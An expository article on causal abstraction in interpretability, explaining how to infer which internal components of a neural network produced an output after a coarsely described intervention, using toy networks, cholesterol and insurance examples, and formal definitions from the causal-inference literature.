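# Inferring the Internal Causes of a Model's Output from High-Level Interventions

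## The question and the causal terms it uses

Inferring the internal causes of a model's output from high-level interventions means working out which individual components of a neural network produced an output after someone changed the network's internal state. The output is known, but the change is described only in coarse terms, such as "the concept of Texas was suppressed". No single method or research field goes by this name. The tools come from causal inference, from the theory of when a coarse description of a system is faithful to a detailed one, and from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

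*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, where the experiment took place. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Using a more readable stand-in for the network, the researchers had identified internal units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and had grouped related features by hand. One group corresponded to Texas. When they suppressed it and activated a California group, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

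"Texas swapped for California" summarizes many settings. Each group contains several features, each feature is spread over many neurons, and the experimenters had to choose how strongly to intervene. (Some of their other swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.) Another team could make a swap with the same description using different features and strengths. The experimenters know the exact settings, but a reader who has only the description and the output "Sacramento" doesn't, and can't tell whether one feature caused most of the effect or the whole group was needed.

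### Neural networks as causal models

The standard language for such questions is the structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its direct causes and possibly from random background factors. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write each variable as

$$X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for the background noise. The sign := marks a one-way assignment. Algebra might let someone solve the equation for a parent, but the result would not describe how the parent gets its value.

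An intervention, written do(X=x), sets the variable X from outside by replacing its function with the constant x and leaving every other function unchanged. Observing that X equals x gives information about what caused X, but setting X to x does not. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the difference with two genes that correlate equally well with a physical trait. Gene A causes the trait, so knocking it out lowers the trait, but gene B only shares a common cause with the trait, so knocking it out has no effect.

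A neural network fits this scheme almost directly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the graph of computations in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as the causal graph. The inputs determine every activation, and do() overrides an activation with a new value. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) does the same for simpler layered networks, where the functions $f_i$ are the weights, biases and nonlinearities. This doesn't imply that a network has learned anything about causation in the world, and *The Hydra Effect* explicitly rejects that reading.

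The functions in a structural causal model are conjectures in medicine or economics, but for a neural network they are stored in a file. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) stress that researchers can measure and set a network's small-scale variables with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies.

### Low-level variables, high-level variables and the map between them

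A post from the Stanford AI Lab points out that deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems whose causal relationships are all known, yet no one can tell from the arithmetic whether a model is safe to deploy. People want explanations in coarser terms.

The analysis needs both low-level variables, which are detailed quantities of the system such as single activations, and high-level variables, which are coarser quantities computed from them. The Stanford post gives a small example, a network that has three hidden neurons and adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that a particular hidden neuron stores the sum of the first two inputs. The neuron's activation is a low-level variable, and the sum is a high-level one.

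The abstraction map is the function that gives the high-level state for each low-level state. Geiger and colleagues build it in two steps. They first divide the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each high-level variable, with one further cell for leftovers. Then they give each cell $\Pi_X$ a function $\pi_X$ that turns a setting of the cell into a value of the high-level variable X. Applied cell by cell to a low-level state v, these functions make up the whole map:

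$$\tau(v) = \bigcup_{X} \pi_X(v_{\Pi_X})$$

When concepts are spread over overlapping sets of neurons, as in the Texas case, no such division exists at first. Geiger and colleagues therefore change coordinates, for example by a rotation, until the concepts line up with separate variables.

The map usually sends many low-level states to one high-level state, so a high-level state usually doesn't identify a single low-level state. The leftover cell contains the unmapped variables, which Geiger and colleagues call "forgotten". These variables don't affect the high-level description whatever value they take, but they are still part of the network's computation. Leaving them out assumes that they don't matter, which may be wrong.

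A high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the two agree under a map from the network to the high-level model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes the idea in roughly these terms. Geiger and colleagues state it as an equation, in which intervening on the network and then applying the map should give the same result as making the corresponding intervention directly in the high-level model. This requires, in part, the abstract invariance condition, which is that low-level states with the same high-level value have the same high-level effects downstream.

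### Forward and backward questions

"What would this change do?" is a forward question, and "What produced this output?" is a backward one. Statisticians call these the effects of causes and the causes of effects, a distinction that goes back to John Stuart Mill in 1843. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) distinguishes it from the difference between general and particular claims, with which it is easily confused. A forward question can concern a single case, such as what the California swap will do on the Dallas prompt.

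*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) treats the forward and backward questions as distinct kinds of inference, and agrees with Mill that the backward one is much harder. Laplace had introduced the subject by using Bayes' theorem to get from one to the other, working out how probable an effect is under each candidate cause and then inverting. The Dallas example shows why this isn't enough. Bayes' theorem can give the probability that the Texas features were active, given that the model said "Austin", but this doesn't settle whether the model would have said "Austin" without them. It might have, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut to the answer operating alongside the two-step route through Texas.

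The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not by itself settle questions on the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations correlate with refusal? A yes shows that someone could read refusal off this layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal.
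- Intervention: does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? A yes shows that editing here works under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may exist, and new attacks may get past this one.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? An answer holds for that one run.

The forward question belongs to the level of intervention. The backward question is whether an output that has already occurred would have occurred without the candidate cause, which places it at the level of counterfactuals. Dawid (2014) is generally wary of counterfactuals, but concedes in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* that some form of counterfactual logic looks unavoidable for reasoning about the causes of effects.

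The extra level also uses the observed outcome as evidence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a small example. Let X be random noise and let Y := 3X + U, where U is also noise, with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone observes X = 2 and Y = 6.5 and asks what Y would have been if X had been 1. The calculation takes three steps. Abduction uses the evidence to infer the noise. Since 6.5 = 3·2 + U, U was 0.5. Action sets X to 1. Prediction then computes Y with the inferred noise, which gives 3·1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The plain intervention do(X=1) skips abduction, so it yields only a distribution for Y, with mean 3 and variance 1.

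Dawid objects to using the same tools for both questions, a position *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) defends at length. Part of the worry is that the functions in a structural causal model are assumed, and counterfactual answers depend heavily on them. The worry mostly doesn't apply to the low-level variables of a neural network, whose functions are known, but it fully applies to high-level variables, whose functions are hypotheses.

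The same split helps in assessing a claim in *Position*. Joshi and colleagues hold that statements about what a model would have output on the same prompt, under an intervention nobody performed, remain largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for an exact edit to stored activations, because a researcher with the weights can perform the edit on the same prompt and observe the output. If the network is deterministic, there is no noise to update, so the abduction step is unnecessary and the counterfactual answer is the same as the interventional one. The pessimism is more justified when the imagined change is to a concept ("had the model not recognised the request as harmful") and nobody has specified what that change means for the activations.

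### What may be unknown, and what a rerun recovers

A backward question about a network is harder the more information about the run is missing. The realisation can be missing, meaning which of the low-level changes that fit the high-level description actually occurred. The upstream conditions can also be missing: the prompt, the earlier conversation, and the activations in the layers before the intervention. A realisation and its upstream conditions together make up an intervention history. Finally, the random draws can be missing, mainly those the sampler makes when it picks each token (a word or word-piece) from the model's probabilities.

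Upstream conditions are the easiest to recover. Rerunning the model with the same weights and complete input regenerates every activation, so nobody needs to have stored them. A log that omits a hidden system prompt or a retrieved document is not enough.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from an AI company, explains why hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt even when the sampler always takes the most probable token. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. Summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. In a hosted model, the order changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together, which rises and falls with traffic. Contrary to a common suspicion, parallel hardware does not shuffle the order at random: the same matrix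 multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave identical bits every time. Rounding discrepancies are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. For an exact rerun, a researcher therefore has to match the batch size as well as the prompt, but users of a hosted model have no record of the batch size.

Random draws can be recovered if someone stored them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) represents the sampler as a structural causal model in which the program adds a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This makes the draws explicit, so a program can store them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does so, then changes the prompt and adds the stored draws to the new scores.

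If nobody stored the random draws, they can still be partly inferred from the observed token. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) both infer a distribution over the noise from the output text, which is the abduction step again. Suppose token A had probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, the sampler picked A, and some intervention would have cut A to 0.3. A fresh run after the intervention gives A 30 percent of the time. The run that already happened would still have given A under the intervention with a probability of 50 percent (0.3/0.6), because its draws are known to have favoured A. This result depends on the Gumbel form of the sampler. A sampler that had the same probabilities but used its noise differently could give another answer.

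The realisation is a different problem. If the experimenter saved which activations to change and what values to use, a rerun reproduces it. If the record contains only the high-level description, full access to the weights doesn't help much, because the choice of realisation was made outside the network. Suppose a company offers a control labelled "less formal" and doesn't disclose what it does to the activations. A researcher who has the model could try every change that fits the label and discard those that fail to reproduce the output, but several may remain.

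### The toy network

A network small enough to check by hand will serve for the calculations from here on. It has three components, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, each of which is either 0 or 1, and one output:

$$Y = h_1 \text{ OR } (h_2 \text{ AND } h_3)$$

The high-level model has a single internal variable, the sum

$$S = h_1 + h_2$$

Component $h_3$ is unmapped, meaning the high-level model omits it as irrelevant. It equals 1 in half of cases, regardless of the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The toy example has no sampler, so $h_3$ represents an unrecorded upstream condition.

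The abstraction map takes the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ to its sum, $S = h_1 + h_2$. Only (0,0) gives S = 0, and only (1,1) gives S = 2, so each of those high-level values fixes both components. S = 1 does not fix them, so an experimenter can carry out do(S=1) by setting $(h_1, h_2)$ to either (1,0) or (0,1).

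## One high-level intervention, many low-level changes

In the toy network, the two ways of carrying out do(S=1) have different effects on Y. Setting $(h_1, h_2)$ to (1,0) gives Y = 1 every time, but setting it to (0,1) gives Y = 1 only when $h_3$ = 1, which is half the time. So do(S=1) has no single effect on Y, even if we know every function in the network.

### Total cholesterol

The standard example of this problem is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the simplified version that theorists use, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Two diets can change total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, because they change the two kinds in different proportions.

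Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, used this case to define the problem. They call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when the variable's value doesn't fix the values of the underlying variables that do the causal work. Their invented numbers are these:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
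| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

For someone whose HDL and LDL are both low, raising total cholesterol to medium through LDL doubles the risk from 0.4 to 0.8, while doing so through HDL cuts the risk to 0.1.

A randomised trial doesn't solve this problem, because it measures only the effect of the drug the researchers happened to use. They couldn't tell from its data that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider such a result misleading if it is reported without saying that other answers are possible. They list three honest alternatives: report the whole range (0.1 or 0.8), put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or say "can't tell".

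The ambiguity also extends to side effects. In the same example, HDL causes a second disease, with probability 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Raising total cholesterol through LDL doesn't change the risk of that disease, but raising it through HDL greatly increases the risk. An analyst who assumes that manipulations are unambiguous would conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease, while one who allows for ambiguity would answer "can't tell".

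The same intervention on a coarse variable can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that medium total cholesterol gives a heart disease risk of 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Manipulating total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on the second disease still depends on the method.

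In their example, the determinate case requires two probabilities to be exactly equal, a coincidence that standard methods for learning causal structure from data assume does not occur. In a neural network, the equality can hold by construction. If the next layer depends on a group of neurons only through one weighted sum, and the high-level variable is that sum, then every realisation of a given value has the same effect on the next layer.

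### The abstract invariance condition

The determinate case meets a general requirement, the abstract invariance condition, that the toy network does not. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, build abstraction maps much as Geiger and colleagues do. In one of their examples, a scientist studying how food affects body mass index replaces carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, using the formula 4C + 9F + 4P. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both come to 36 calories, so the map treats them as the same. The replacement is safe only if the two also affect body mass index in the same way.

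*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the formal version, which goes as follows in the notation used so far. Let v and v′ be two low-level states and u a setting of the background factors. For each high-level variable X, let $F_X(v,u)$ be the values that the low-level functions would produce for the cell $\Pi_X$ if they took their inputs from v and u. The condition is

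$$\tau(v)=\tau(v') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_X\big(F_X(v,u)\big)=\pi_X\big(F_X(v',u)\big)\quad\text{for every } X \text{ and } u$$

In words: states that share a high-level description must lead to values that share one too, whatever the background.

The toy network violates this only at S = 1. The states (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), written in the order $h_1, h_2, h_3$, both have S = 1, but the first gives Y = 1 and the second gives Y = 0. The other two values of S each give a single value of Y, with Y = 0 when S = 0 and Y = 1 when S = 2.

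A second violation is easier to overlook. The states (0,1,0) and (0,1,1) realise S = 1 in the same way and differ only in the unmapped component $h_3$, yet Y is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Always using (0,1) to realise S = 1 would therefore remove the first violation but not the second.

### Restricting the interventions

One way to keep a high-level model is to rule out the interventions that cause the trouble. Rubenstein and colleagues did this in 2017 by attaching a list of allowed interventions to each model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate and criticise the proposal. It uses the abstraction map τ for states and a separate map ω that matches each allowed low-level intervention with a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

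$$P_H^{\,\omega(i)}=\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big)$$

This is the same kind of agreement that Geiger and colleagues require, stated for probability distributions. The left side is the high-level model's prediction, and the right side is the coarse description of what i actually does.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a model that tracks only group totals works well. This depends on allowing interventions only on the advertisements. If someone could set voter 3's ballot directly, it is unclear which change to the group totals would be the matching high-level intervention.

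In the toy network, which high-level rule is exact depends on the list of allowed interventions. Suppose the interventions on the list set $(h_1, h_2)$ to (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1). The rule "Y = 1 whenever S is at least 1" is then exact. If (0,1) replaces (1,0), a different rule is exact, in which S = 1 gives Y = 1 half the time. Both models pass the test, but they disagree about do(S=1). The ambiguity is now in the choice of list rather than in the model, so readers learn little from a claim that a high-level model is exact unless they also know the list.

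Beckers and Halpern also object that exact transformations are too easy to obtain. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model has only one background setting with positive probability, then two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. Part of their remedy is to stop people from choosing ω freely. In a τ-abstraction, the state map τ determines which interventions match. They apply τ to all the low-level states compatible with a low-level intervention. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, the two interventions match. If no high-level intervention fits, the low-level one is excluded from the allowed interventions.

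Setting $h_1$ = 1 alone in the toy network fails this test because S can then be 1 or 2 but not 0, and no intervention on S has that effect. Setting the pair to (1,0) or (0,1) passes, and both match do(S=1). A τ-abstraction must also get the outcome right in every background setting, so the network can't have one while both realisations remain on the list. An analyst can still remove one by hand. Strong τ-abstraction, a stricter version, prevents this by including every low-level intervention that τ can match, so the toy network fails it.

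The stricter standard also excludes some reasonable high-level models. Beckers and Halpern give the example of describing a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its velocity, height and mass. This description is not a strong abstraction because some interventions set only the mass, but it works well if people always set all three quantities together.

### How the realisation can create or hide confounding

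Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, doubt that such restrictions will often suit the totals and averages people use in practice. They instead define do($\bar x$) on a total $\bar X$ to include a probability distribution over the low-level states that add up to $\bar x$. The effect is then well defined, but it depends on that distribution as well as on the total.

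The choice of realisation can change the size of an effect, and Zhu and colleagues show that it can also confound two variables without any common cause. Variables are confounded when their association in ordinary data differs from the effect of intervening, usually because of a hidden common cause.

Their example has two identical shops, each selling two products, one priced higher than the other. Sales of the two products vary independently, and the owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that the prices are $1 and $3, each product sells 10 items a day on average, and their sales vary equally. Average daily revenue is then $40. On days when total sales happen to be 22 items, each product sells 11 on average, and revenue averages $44.

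Owner A brings total sales to 22 by reproducing the usual mix of products on days with 22 sales, and gets $44 on average. This matches the ordinary data, so the relation looks unconfounded. Owner B lets the cheap product sell as usual and advertises the expensive one until the total reaches 22. That gives about 10 cheap items and 12 expensive ones, for $46. Owner B would wrongly conclude that something confounds sales and revenue.

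In general, with prices $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ and sales variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$, owner A finds that each extra sale adds

$$\frac{\alpha_1\sigma_1^2+\alpha_2\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

to revenue on average, while owner B finds that it adds $\alpha_2$. They agree only when the prices are equal.

The choice of low-level changes can also hide real confounding. Suppose that every customer who buys a discounted item also buys one at full price. Promotions then raise both full-price sales and revenue from discounted items, so they are a common cause. If the owner raises full-price sales some other way, revenue from discounted items doesn't rise, and the intervention should expose the confounding. But if full prices vary enough, the owner can choose a mix of products that reproduces both the average and the spread of revenue in the ordinary data. The intervention then matches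 the observations despite the confounding, so a match is weaker evidence against confounding than it seems.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that natural interventions keep the high-level relation unconfounded if nothing confounds the low-level variables. A natural intervention on a total draws the low-level state from the distribution it ordinarily has when the total takes the chosen value, as owner A did. To use this result, the analyst needs to know only that the detailed causal model contains no confounding.

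The drawback is that the result depends on the population. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. Among those with medium total cholesterol, about 73 percent have high LDL and 27 percent have high HDL. A natural intervention that sets total cholesterol to medium therefore gives a heart disease risk of about 0.61. The risk would be lower in a population where high HDL was more common, even if cholesterol affected each person's heart in the same way. For a neural network, the population would be a set of prompts, so the effect of a natural intervention would depend on which prompts the researcher chose.

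Chains of variables need a further check, which matters in any layered system. Suppose the total $\bar X$ affects $\bar Y$, which affects $\bar Z$. Detailed information may pass from the first group of variables to the third without showing up in the middle group's total. Zhu and colleagues prove that the simple chain is a valid summary under natural interventions only if $\bar X$ carries no information about $\bar Z$ once $\bar Y$ is known. Otherwise, the high-level model needs an extra arrow from $\bar X$ to $\bar Z$.

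### Which actions count as interventions

So far we have taken the set of realisations as given. In practice, someone has to decide whether an action was an intervention on the variable. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue that the obvious way of deciding this is circular.

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and that a proper intervention on B doesn't change A. He keeps trying until B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says this confirms her prediction.

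Her prediction had become impossible to refute, because she accepted an action as an intervention on B only if it left A unchanged, and then predicted that A would be unchanged. Even someone who believed that B causes A would have to agree that such an action leaves A unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this for causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a probability distribution attached to each variable. Under the seemingly natural reading of "intervention", every such network that fits the ordinary data also counts as correct about interventions, and no experiment could show otherwise. They also prove that no reading can both avoid this circularity and satisfy four intuitive requirements. The alternative readings they examine may give up some of those requirements, and can in return allow experiments to refute a model.

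Anyone defending a high-level account of a neural network can make the same move. Suppose a researcher claims that S = 1 always produces Y = 1 in the toy network, and a colleague sets the pair to (0,1) on a run where $h_3$ = 0 and gets Y = 0. The researcher could answer that (0,1) was never a genuine case of do(S=1). Dropping interventions from an exact transformation's list after seeing that their results don't fit would be circular in the same way.

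Experimenters have less room to do this with single activations, because the code specifies which numbers they overwrote. For a high-level variable, the obvious protection is to write down, before looking at any outputs, which changes to the activations will count as do(S=1).

### Are ambiguous interventions meaningless?

One response is that a question about an ambiguous intervention is ill-posed. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, attribute a view like this to Pearl, who held that no model can predict the effect of an action unless someone specifies which variables it affects, and how. They read Spirtes and Scheines similarly, which seems a little too strong, since Spirtes and Scheines accept a range of effects as an informative answer and describe cases where the effect is determinate.

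Johnston and colleagues find the principle too strict. Someone who starts a new diet will walk down different supermarket aisles and use different pans, and nobody can list everything that changes. It still seems reasonable to conclude that an overweight person who loses weight on a high-protein diet will lower their risk of heart disease. But "reduce body mass index" also covers gastric surgery and amputation, and a useful causal model needn't account for amputation.

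They propose starting with a list of the actions a decision maker is considering and a model that assigns each one a distribution over outcomes. Treating an action as an intervention on some variable must then be justified. They use the term precedent for the assumption that people have already taken each of these actions in all the relevant circumstances and that the available data include the consequences. Together with a technical assumption about how causal mechanisms vary and a suitable independence in the data, precedent can justify treating the actions as interventions on a variable.

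The second response is more useful for neural networks, because a researcher can often specify the available edits exactly and run each one. But the effects of those edits can still differ. In the toy network, specifying the edits turns an undefined question about do(S=1) into two well-defined questions with different answers. Someone who knows only that S was set to 1 still has to report both answers or weight them.

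### Counterfactability

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to diagnose the problem, putting low-level and high-level variables in a single mathematical space rather than in two separate models. Causal graphs are poorly suited to this because, when one variable is an exact function of others, as the temperature of a gas is of the energies of its particles, generally no graph captures exactly the right independences. A factored space consists of all the combinations of some basic factors, such as the results of several coin flips, and every variable is a function of those factors.

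In this framework, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. It isn't a record of events in time, and it differs from an intervention history, which describes what happened on one run. If the factors of the toy network are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, then the history of S contains $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the history of Y contains all three.

Scott Garrabrant uses this idea to say when a counterfactual about an event is well defined. An event is counterfactable, relative to some features of interest, if it screens off its own history from those features. This means that once we know the event occurred, the factors that determined it give no further information about the features.

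If Y is the feature of interest, the event S = 0 is counterfactable because it determines Y by itself. The event S = 1 isn't, because Y still depends on whether the pair was (1,0) or (0,1). Garrabrant explains that an event like S = 1 leaves out detail needed to answer the question. The remedy is to find a more specific event within it that is counterfactable and involves no additional factors. Here either (1,0) or (0,1) would work, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

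Counterfactability and abstract invariance therefore fail at S = 1 for the same reason, but they aren't equivalent. Abstract invariance applies to a whole abstraction map, while counterfactability applies to one event. The event (0,1) is counterfactable even though Y then depends on $h_3$, because $h_3$ isn't part of that event's history. Abstract invariance, however, fails if $h_3$ is an unmapped low-level variable. It doesn't fail because of $h_3$ if the analyst counts $h_3$ among the background factors, which the condition holds equal on both sides.

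The larger difference is that counterfactability takes into account where a variable's value came from. Abstract invariance ignores this, because an intervention overrides whatever normally determines the variable. Suppose a network satisfies abstract invariance, but the prompt affects the output by two routes, one through S and one that bypasses it, like the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found beside the route through Texas. Even if we know that S = 0, the prompt still gives us information about the output, so the event S = 0 isn't counterfactable. Garrabrant represents an ordinary intervention by a more specific event, that S would be 0 whatever its causes were. The prompt isn't in the history of that event, so the second route no longer matters.

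## Averaging over the low-level changes

If all we know is that someone set S to 1 in the toy network, we can combine the two conflicting effects into one number by averaging them. Let R(s) be the set of realisations of do(S=s). Each realisation r gets a realisation weight w(r), the probability that r is the change that carried out the intervention, and the weights sum to 1. (They have nothing to do with the network's own parameters, which people also call weights.) The averaged effect is

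$$P(Y=y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_{r\in R(s)} w(r)\,P(Y=y\mid do(r))$$

The effects on the right are properties of the network, and a researcher with access to it can measure each one by making the corresponding edit on many inputs. The realisation weights describe how someone chose among the edits, so they must come from outside the network.

The pair (1,0) always gives Y = 1, and (0,1) gives Y = 1 half the time. With equal weights, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the pair is (1,0) in 10 percent of ordinary runs and (0,1) in 40 percent, weights in the same proportion are 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A weight of w on (1,0) gives an average of (1 + w)/2, so the average is always between 0.5 and 1. This forward calculation does not use the output that the network actually produced.

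An average can be misleading about the edits behind it, and no particular edit has an effect of 0.75 or 0.6. In the cholesterol example, the risk of heart disease starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.8 by the LDL route or falls to 0.1 by the HDL route. With a weight of 3/7 on the LDL route, the average risk is exactly 0.4, which makes it look as if raising total cholesterol has no effect on heart disease.

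The formula also assumes that the choice of realisation doesn't depend on $h_3$. Suppose that a controller reads $h_3$ before acting, and uses (0,1) when $h_3$ = 1 and (1,0) when $h_3$ = 0. Each realisation still occurs half the time, but Y is now always 1. A controller with the opposite habit gets Y = 1 only half the time. So the same equal weights are compatible with 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To cover such cases, the weights have to depend on the upstream conditions u:

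$$P(Y=y\mid do(S=s))=\sum_{u}P(u)\sum_{r\in R(s)} w(r\mid u)\,P(Y=y\mid do(r),u)$$

This version averages over intervention histories. It reduces to the simpler formula when w(r | u) is the same for every u.

### Expected and worst-case error

One can also keep a high-level model that makes a single prediction for do(S=1) and measure its error, instead of averaging the effects. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) develop this approach in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, using a climate example. Earlier researchers had compressed wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific into two coarse variables, one of which had a state corresponding to El Niño. Many different wind maps count as the same coarse wind state, so the coarse model predicts their effects on temperature only approximately.

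To measure the error, an analyst first needs a distance d between high-level states. It depends on the purpose: a researcher who doesn't care about predictions of someone's height can give height no weight in the distance. Then, for each low-level intervention i and each background setting u, the analyst computes two high-level states. One comes from running the detailed model and applying the abstraction map τ to the result. The other comes from translating i into its high-level counterpart ω(i) and running the high-level model. The error in that case is the distance between them,

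$$e(i,u)=d\big(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\;M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\big)$$

where $\tau_U$ matches the background settings of the two models. (Beckers and colleagues use whichever matching makes the high-level model look best.) If the largest error over all i and u is at most α, the high-level model is what they call a τ-α approximate abstraction. With α = 0 it is an exact one.

There are other ways to combine the errors, and the choice can matter a great deal. Take the rule "Y = 1 whenever S is at least 1", let the distance be the difference in Y, and treat $h_3$ as a background factor. The rule is always right when someone sets S to 0 or 2. For do(S=1), the error is

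| How the errors are combined | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst realisation, worst value of $h_3$ | 1 |
| Worst realisation, average over $h_3$ | 0.5 |
| Average over both, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average over both, equal weights | 0.25 |

Beckers and colleagues argue that the worst case is often irrelevant. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the mean is 70°F. If the heater has a fan, a fairly even temperature is much more likely. They represent such knowledge with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each low-level intervention was the one that carried out a given high-level intervention. These probabilities are again realisation weights. Their expected error averages the error over this distribution and over the background settings, then takes the largest average across high-level interventions. For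 people who mind large errors much more than small ones, they also offer the probability that the error exceeds some threshold.

The fan argument works because nothing in the room selects for strange temperature patterns. It is weaker when someone, such as an attacker or a red team, searches for edits that fit a description and still change the model's behaviour. Such a search finds the rare realisations, so the first two rows of the table are more relevant than the last two.

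Their definition averages the distances between individual runs instead of comparing averages, although the caption to one of their diagrams describes comparing averages. When S = 1, Y is 1 on three quarters of the runs and 0 on the rest, so with equal weights its average is 0.75. A high-level model that predicts a score of 0.75 for S = 1 gets this average exactly right, but its prediction is off by 0.25 or 0.75 on every run, and its average error is 0.375. Always predicting 1 gives a smaller average error, 0.25, even though it gets the average of Y wrong. A model can therefore predict the average effect of do(S=1) correctly and still predict single runs poorly, which matters because a backward question is about a single run.

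Errors can also grow in moving from the low level to the high level. Interpretability researchers often replace the network with a more readable stand-in, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and then describe the stand-in in terms of concepts. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the stand-in is always within α of the network in low-level terms, and the concept-level description fits the stand-in exactly, then the description is within kα of the network. The factor k is the most that the abstraction map stretches the gap between stand-in and network under any allowed intervention. If the map contains a threshold ("the Texas concept is on when the feature sum exceeds 5"), a tiny numerical gap can flip the concept, so k may be very large.

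### Projected abstractions

Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, build the averaging into the high-level model. They illustrate this with two insurance companies that sell three plans. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, plan 3 is expensive, and a data scientist wants to record only "cheap" or "expensive". Company A, the more reputable one, sells plan 1 to 40 percent of its customers, plan 2 to 10 percent and plan 3 to 50 percent. For company B, the figures are 10, 40 and 50 percent.

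"Give this customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous between a success rate of 0.9 and one of 0.1, which violates the abstract invariance condition. The construction deals with this in four steps:

1. Split the plan into a recorded part (cheap or expensive) and an unrecorded remainder (which of the cheap plans it is). The two parts together determine the plan.
2. Move the remainder in with the background factors, so that the high-level model treats it as noise.
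3. Give the remainder a probability distribution, namely how common each cheap plan is among the cheap plans that the customer's company sells.
4. Let the high-level model work out whether a claim succeeds by putting the plan back together from its two parts and applying the original low-level function.

After this, setting the plan to "cheap" is a fixed intervention in the high-level model and a random one in the low-level model. In causal inference, an intervention that draws a variable's value from a distribution is called a soft intervention. Company A's cheap plans are plan 1 in 80 percent of cases, so the success rate for its customers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For company B's customers, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

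In general, a low-level setting c of the variables behind a high-level variable gets the weight

$$w(c)=P(c\mid \tau(c)=v,\ \mathbf{pa})$$

where v is the value that the intervention sets and **pa** stands for the values of the high-level variable's direct causes. When there are hidden common causes, a further term takes account of them.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that the resulting model agrees with the low-level one on every question stated in high-level terms, including counterfactual questions. To compare the two models, they translate each high-level intervention into a random low-level one, using the weights from step 3. The theorem therefore shows only that the high-level model handles those weights consistently, not that the weights describe what anyone actually did.

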